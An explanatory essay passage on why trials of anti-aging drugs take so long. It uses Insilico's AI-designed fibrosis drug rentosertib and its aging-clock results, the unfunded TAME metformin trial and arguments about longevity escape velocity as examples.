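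If the drug cuts the death rate by 20 percent, *h* is 0.8 and the trial needs about 630 deaths. Suppose 10,000 people take part and 1.8 percent of them die each year across both groups. That is 180 deaths a year, so the trial takes three and a half years.

| Fall in death rate | Deaths needed | Time with 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,800 | 16 years |
| 20% | 630 | 3.5 years |
| 30% | 250 | 16 months |
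| 50% | 65 | 4 months |

These times leave out recruitment and assume that the drug has its full effect at once. The benefit of a drug that slows aging would instead build up over the years. An adult's yearly risk of death doubles about every eight years. If a drug stopped aging completely in people with a 1.8 percent yearly risk, their risk would stay at that level while the placebo group's rose. Over the first three and a half years, the treated group would have only about 14 percent fewer deaths. A trial of 10,000 people that ended then would have about an even chance of missing the effect.

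Proving that aging has ended, rather than just slowed, would take much longer. The next table shows the yearly risk of death in each case.

| Years since the trial began | Placebo | Aging at half speed | Aging stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 8 | 3.6% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 7.2% | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| 24 | 14.4% | 5.1% | 1.8% |

After eight years, a large trial could distinguish a drug that stops aging from one that halves its speed. A drug that slowed aging by 90 percent would be harder to tell from one that stopped it, because the yearly risk of death would have risen only from 1.8 to 1.9 percent. Among 5,000 treated people, that means about 97 deaths a year instead of 90, and chance alone often moves such a count by ten. After 24 years the risk would be 2.2 percent, which is easier to distinguish from 1.8. Even then, nobody would know whether the treatment still worked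 at age 110.

### From an AI-chosen target to a late-stage trial

Insilico's drug rentosertib shows how much of this time AI has saved so far. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue stiffens the lungs. Patients typically survive two to four years after diagnosis, and existing drugs slow the damage but don't reverse it.

The company's software combined measurements of scarred tissue with research papers and patents, and ranked proteins by their likely role in both scarring and aging. It chose TNIK, a protein few people had considered a target for this disease. A second program then generated molecules that might block TNIK. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that going from the target to a candidate drug took about 18 months.

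Insilico announced that candidate in February 2021. The human trials then went as follows:

1. In Phase I, researchers tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy volunteers.
2. In Phase IIa, 71 patients took a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. Among those taking 60 milligrams once a day, the amount of air they could breathe out after a full breath rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres. It fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group.
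3. Phase III began in July 2026. Respiratory Therapy reports that it will enroll 320 patients at 47 centres in China, treat them for 52 weeks and measure how fast their lung capacity declines.

The decisive Phase III trial began more than five years after the design was finished. If the design had taken no time, the trial might have begun in early 2025 instead of mid-2026.

Insilico saved some time by going straight from Phase IIa to Phase III in China, as Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports. As a result, the company knows less about its drug than it otherwise would as it enters its largest trial. Several other drugs for the disease have failed at this stage in the past decade, according to Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF*. Safety is also a concern because seven patients in Phase IIa stopped treatment after signs of liver damage, four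 of whom were also taking nintedanib, one of the existing drugs.

### Six clocks and 42 patients

In September 2026, Insilico reported that rentosertib might also affect aging. The evidence came from aging clocks, statistical models that estimate biological age from molecular measurements such as blood proteins. *Proteomic aging clocks in epidemiological studies* (Xiao, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers train such models on large sets of protein data. If a 67-year-old's blood proteins resemble those of a typical 70-year-old, the clock gives an age of 70. Some clocks predict the risk of death instead of age.

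The researchers measured 2,841 proteins in blood from 42 of the 71 patients, taken before treatment and after two, four and twelve weeks. They then applied six clocks, all of which tended to give lower ages to treated patients than to those on placebo. The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers* reports that the largest effect came at week four in patients taking 30 milligrams twice a day. These patients were 2.7 to 3.5 years younger than expected on the clocks that predict age in years.

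Six clocks, three doses and three follow-up dates gave 54 comparisons. Arab 48's *دواء صممه الذكاء الاصطناعي يعكس مؤشرات الشيخوخة* (2026) reports that 21 met the researchers' standard for statistical significance. At the usual 5 percent threshold, chance would produce about three, so the drug probably did change something in the blood. But the 21 results aren't independent, because they come from the same few people.

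Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, found the agreement between the clocks more convincing than the size of the effect, because the clocks were built by people using different data and different proteins. The agreement makes it less likely that a quirk of one model produced the result, but it doesn't show what changed in the patients. Lung fibrosis involves inflammation, which alters many blood proteins, so a drug that eased the disease could make all six clocks give lower ages without slowing aging elsewhere in the body.

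The researchers looked for signs of an effect beyond the lungs. The dose that most lowered the age predicted by the clocks wasn't the one that helped the lungs most, and changes in lung function explained little of the change in predicted age. Digital Trends' *An AI-designed drug might help slow aging, but we’re not there yet* points out that both groups took 60 milligrams a day, in one dose or two. The contrast is interesting but weak evidence, because the 42 people were divided among four groups of ten or eleven. A drug can also reduce inflammation without increasing how much air a patient can breathe out.

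The timing is another reason for doubt. If a drug stopped aging completely, after four weeks a patient would be four weeks younger than expected. A three-year drop in that time can't come from slower aging. Either the drug reversed years of damage within a month, or the clocks responded to something that can change quickly, such as inflammation.

Vadim Gladyshev, a Harvard biologist who helped build one of the clocks and worked on the study, calls the result the first clear evidence that a treatment can lower predicted biological age. He also acknowledges the small sample and the unreliability of aging clocks, according to The Week's *AI may have cracked the anti-aging code*. The Phase III trial won't settle the question, because it mainly measures lung capacity and gives rentosertib once a day instead of on the schedule that lowered predicted age most.

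### What would make a clock good enough?

An aging clock could save years if regulators accepted it as a surrogate, a measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about. Many clocks already predict who will die sooner, but that isn't enough, because changing a predictor doesn't always change the outcome.

Cardiologists learned this in a trial of drugs for irregular heartbeats. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, and the drugs suppressed those heartbeats. But in results published in 1991, more than twice as many patients died on two of the drugs as on placebo.

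Blood pressure became an acceptable surrogate because many trials of drugs that work in different ways showed that lowering it prevents strokes and heart attacks. An aging clock would need similar evidence, from several kinds of treatment, that when a treatment lowers the clock's age estimate by a certain amount, survival improves by a predictable amount. Fight Aging!'s *What Can Be Learned About Aging Clocks from Existing Clinical Trial Data* explains that, at present, any clock may overstate or understate a treatment's effect, and nobody can know which in advance.

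Validating an aging clock takes long trials like those it is supposed to replace, but some of those trials have already happened. Where doctors kept blood samples and recorded later deaths, researchers can apply new clocks to the old blood. Machine researchers could help a great deal by building better clocks and testing them against every suitable collection. They would still need examples of treatments that lengthened life, and so far there are few.

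ARPA-H, a US government health research agency, is spending up to $144 million over five years to shorten trials of treatments for aging from decades to one to three years. One team, led from Columbia University, is searching samples from past trials for markers that changed when people took drugs such as metformin and rapamycin. Another, led from Stanford, is building a score to predict death, disease and hospital stays over 20 years. The team is starting from "intrinsic capacity", the World Health Organization's term for a person's combined physical and mental abilities.

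ARPA-H is also paying for a trial called VITAL-H. Texas Public Radio's *San Antonio's Barshop Institute to test three approved drugs for slowing aging* (2026) describes a plan to give 726 people in their sixties rapamycin, the weight-loss drug semaglutide, the diabetes drug dapagliflozin or a placebo for three years. Even if 1.8 percent died each year, only about 39 would die during the trial, far too few to show that a drug extends life. The trial can show whether the drugs preserve people's abilities, which would be valuable in itself.

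### Can regulators approve a drug for aging?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally judges a drug by its effect on a particular disease, and it doesn't recognise aging as a disease. Companies therefore have to choose an age-related disease to treat, as Insilico did.

The best-known attempt to change this is the Targeting Aging with Metformin (TAME) trial. The American Federation for Aging Research's *The TAME Trial* describes a six-year study of more than 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 at 14 research institutions. Doctors would record whether metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, delays a group of illnesses that includes heart disease, cancer and dementia, instead of waiting for deaths. The organisers hope a positive result would lead the FDA to accept aging as an "indication", a condition that a drug can be approved to treat.

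Counting illnesses makes the trial practical. If 1.8 percent of 3,000 people died each year, there would be only 324 deaths in six years, about half the number needed to detect a 20 percent reduction. If 5 percent a year developed one of the illnesses, the trial would collect 630 cases in just over four years.

Leslie reported in March 2026 that TAME had never started, ten years after Nir Barzilai and colleagues proposed it, because they couldn't raise the money. Michigan Public (2024) put the cost at $45 million to $70 million, of which the National Institute on Aging had set aside about $5 million. Companies have little reason to pay, since they can't charge much for an old drug that others can also make. The FDA has been less of an obstacle. Barzilai, who leads the trial, had persuaded the agency to accept the design by 2019, according to *A TAME Attempt to Slow Aging Part 5*.

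The upper estimate of TAME's cost is about half the cost of renting 5,000 brain-scale machines for a year. Researchers had already designed the trial and found a drug to test, so more thinking would have done little to get it started.

### Would better drugs need shorter trials?

Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Researchers need far more people and time to detect a small benefit than a large one. COVID-19 vaccines support his argument. In the Pfizer and BioNTech trial of 2020, 162 people who received a placebo fell ill, compared with eight who received the vaccine. American regulators authorised the vaccine less than five months after the main trial began.

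His argument applies to aging best when a treatment repairs existing damage. If a treatment gave 70-year-olds the death rate of 62-year-olds, it would halve their risk. A trial would need only 65 deaths to show this, which would take less than four years with 1,000 people and about four months with 10,000. His argument works less well for drugs that only slow further damage, since even a perfect one would prevent few deaths at first.

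Small trials also reveal less about safety. If 500 people take a drug and none of them has a particular side effect, that side effect could still occur in as many as one in 170 people. Dying patients might accept that risk, but healthy people who would take the drug for decades might not.

Having many good candidate drugs could create a shortage of trial volunteers. Testing 100 drugs in separate trials of 10,000 people would take a million participants. If all the drugs shared one placebo group of 5,000, it would take 505,000. The Rundown AI's *Insilico’s AI-designed drug shows an early aging signal in lung disease patients* reports that in June 2026 Amodei warned more generally that medical evaluation might struggle to keep up with the number of new drugs.

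### Longevity escape velocity

People who hope to live for centuries need medicine to add more than a year to their remaining life expectancy every year, which is the "escape velocity" that Amodei mentions. They don't need anyone to end aging in one step, or to prove that it has ended.

Suppose a 65-year-old can expect to live 20 more years, and progress adds *g* years to that expectation each year. As a rough guide, the person will live another

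20 / (1 − *g*)

years. If *g* is 0.1, that is about 22 years. If *g* is 0.5, it is 40 years, and as *g* approaches 1 the answer grows without limit. Between 1960 and 2010, American life expectancy at 65 rose from about 14 more years to 19, which makes *g* about 0.1. Progress would have to become ten times as fast to reach escape velocity, and stay that fast.

Amodei expects biology as a whole to advance roughly ten times as fast. But treatments also have to arrive in time to help people who are already old. A 70-year-old American can expect to live about 15 more years, which is less time than one drug usually takes to get from the choice of target to approval. People could take unproven treatments sooner, but some of those treatments might shorten their lives.

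Demographers raise a separate objection. The risk of death doubles about every eight years of age, so halving it at every age adds only about eight years to life expectancy. Raising life expectancy from 80 to 160 would take ten halvings, or a 1,024-fold reduction in risk. Curing individual diseases adds little, because people saved from one soon face the others. Ending all deaths from cancer would add only about three years to American life expectancy.

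S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues tested this reasoning in 2024 with death records from the United States, Hong Kong and eight countries where people live especially long. They found that gains in life expectancy had generally slowed since 1990. They also estimated that no more than 15 percent of women and 5 percent of men are likely to reach 100 in this century.

Forecasts of a limit on life expectancy have failed before. In 1928 the statistician Louis Dublin calculated that American life expectancy could not exceed about 65 years, but it has since passed 78. The halving calculation also assumes that the risk of death keeps doubling every eight years. If a treatment stretched that to 16 years, each halving would add about twice as much life. If aging stopped when the yearly risk was 1.8 percent, people would live another 56 years on average and would still die of accidents, infections and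 other causes. Olshansky and colleagues call radical life extension implausible in this century only if nobody finds a way to slow aging markedly.
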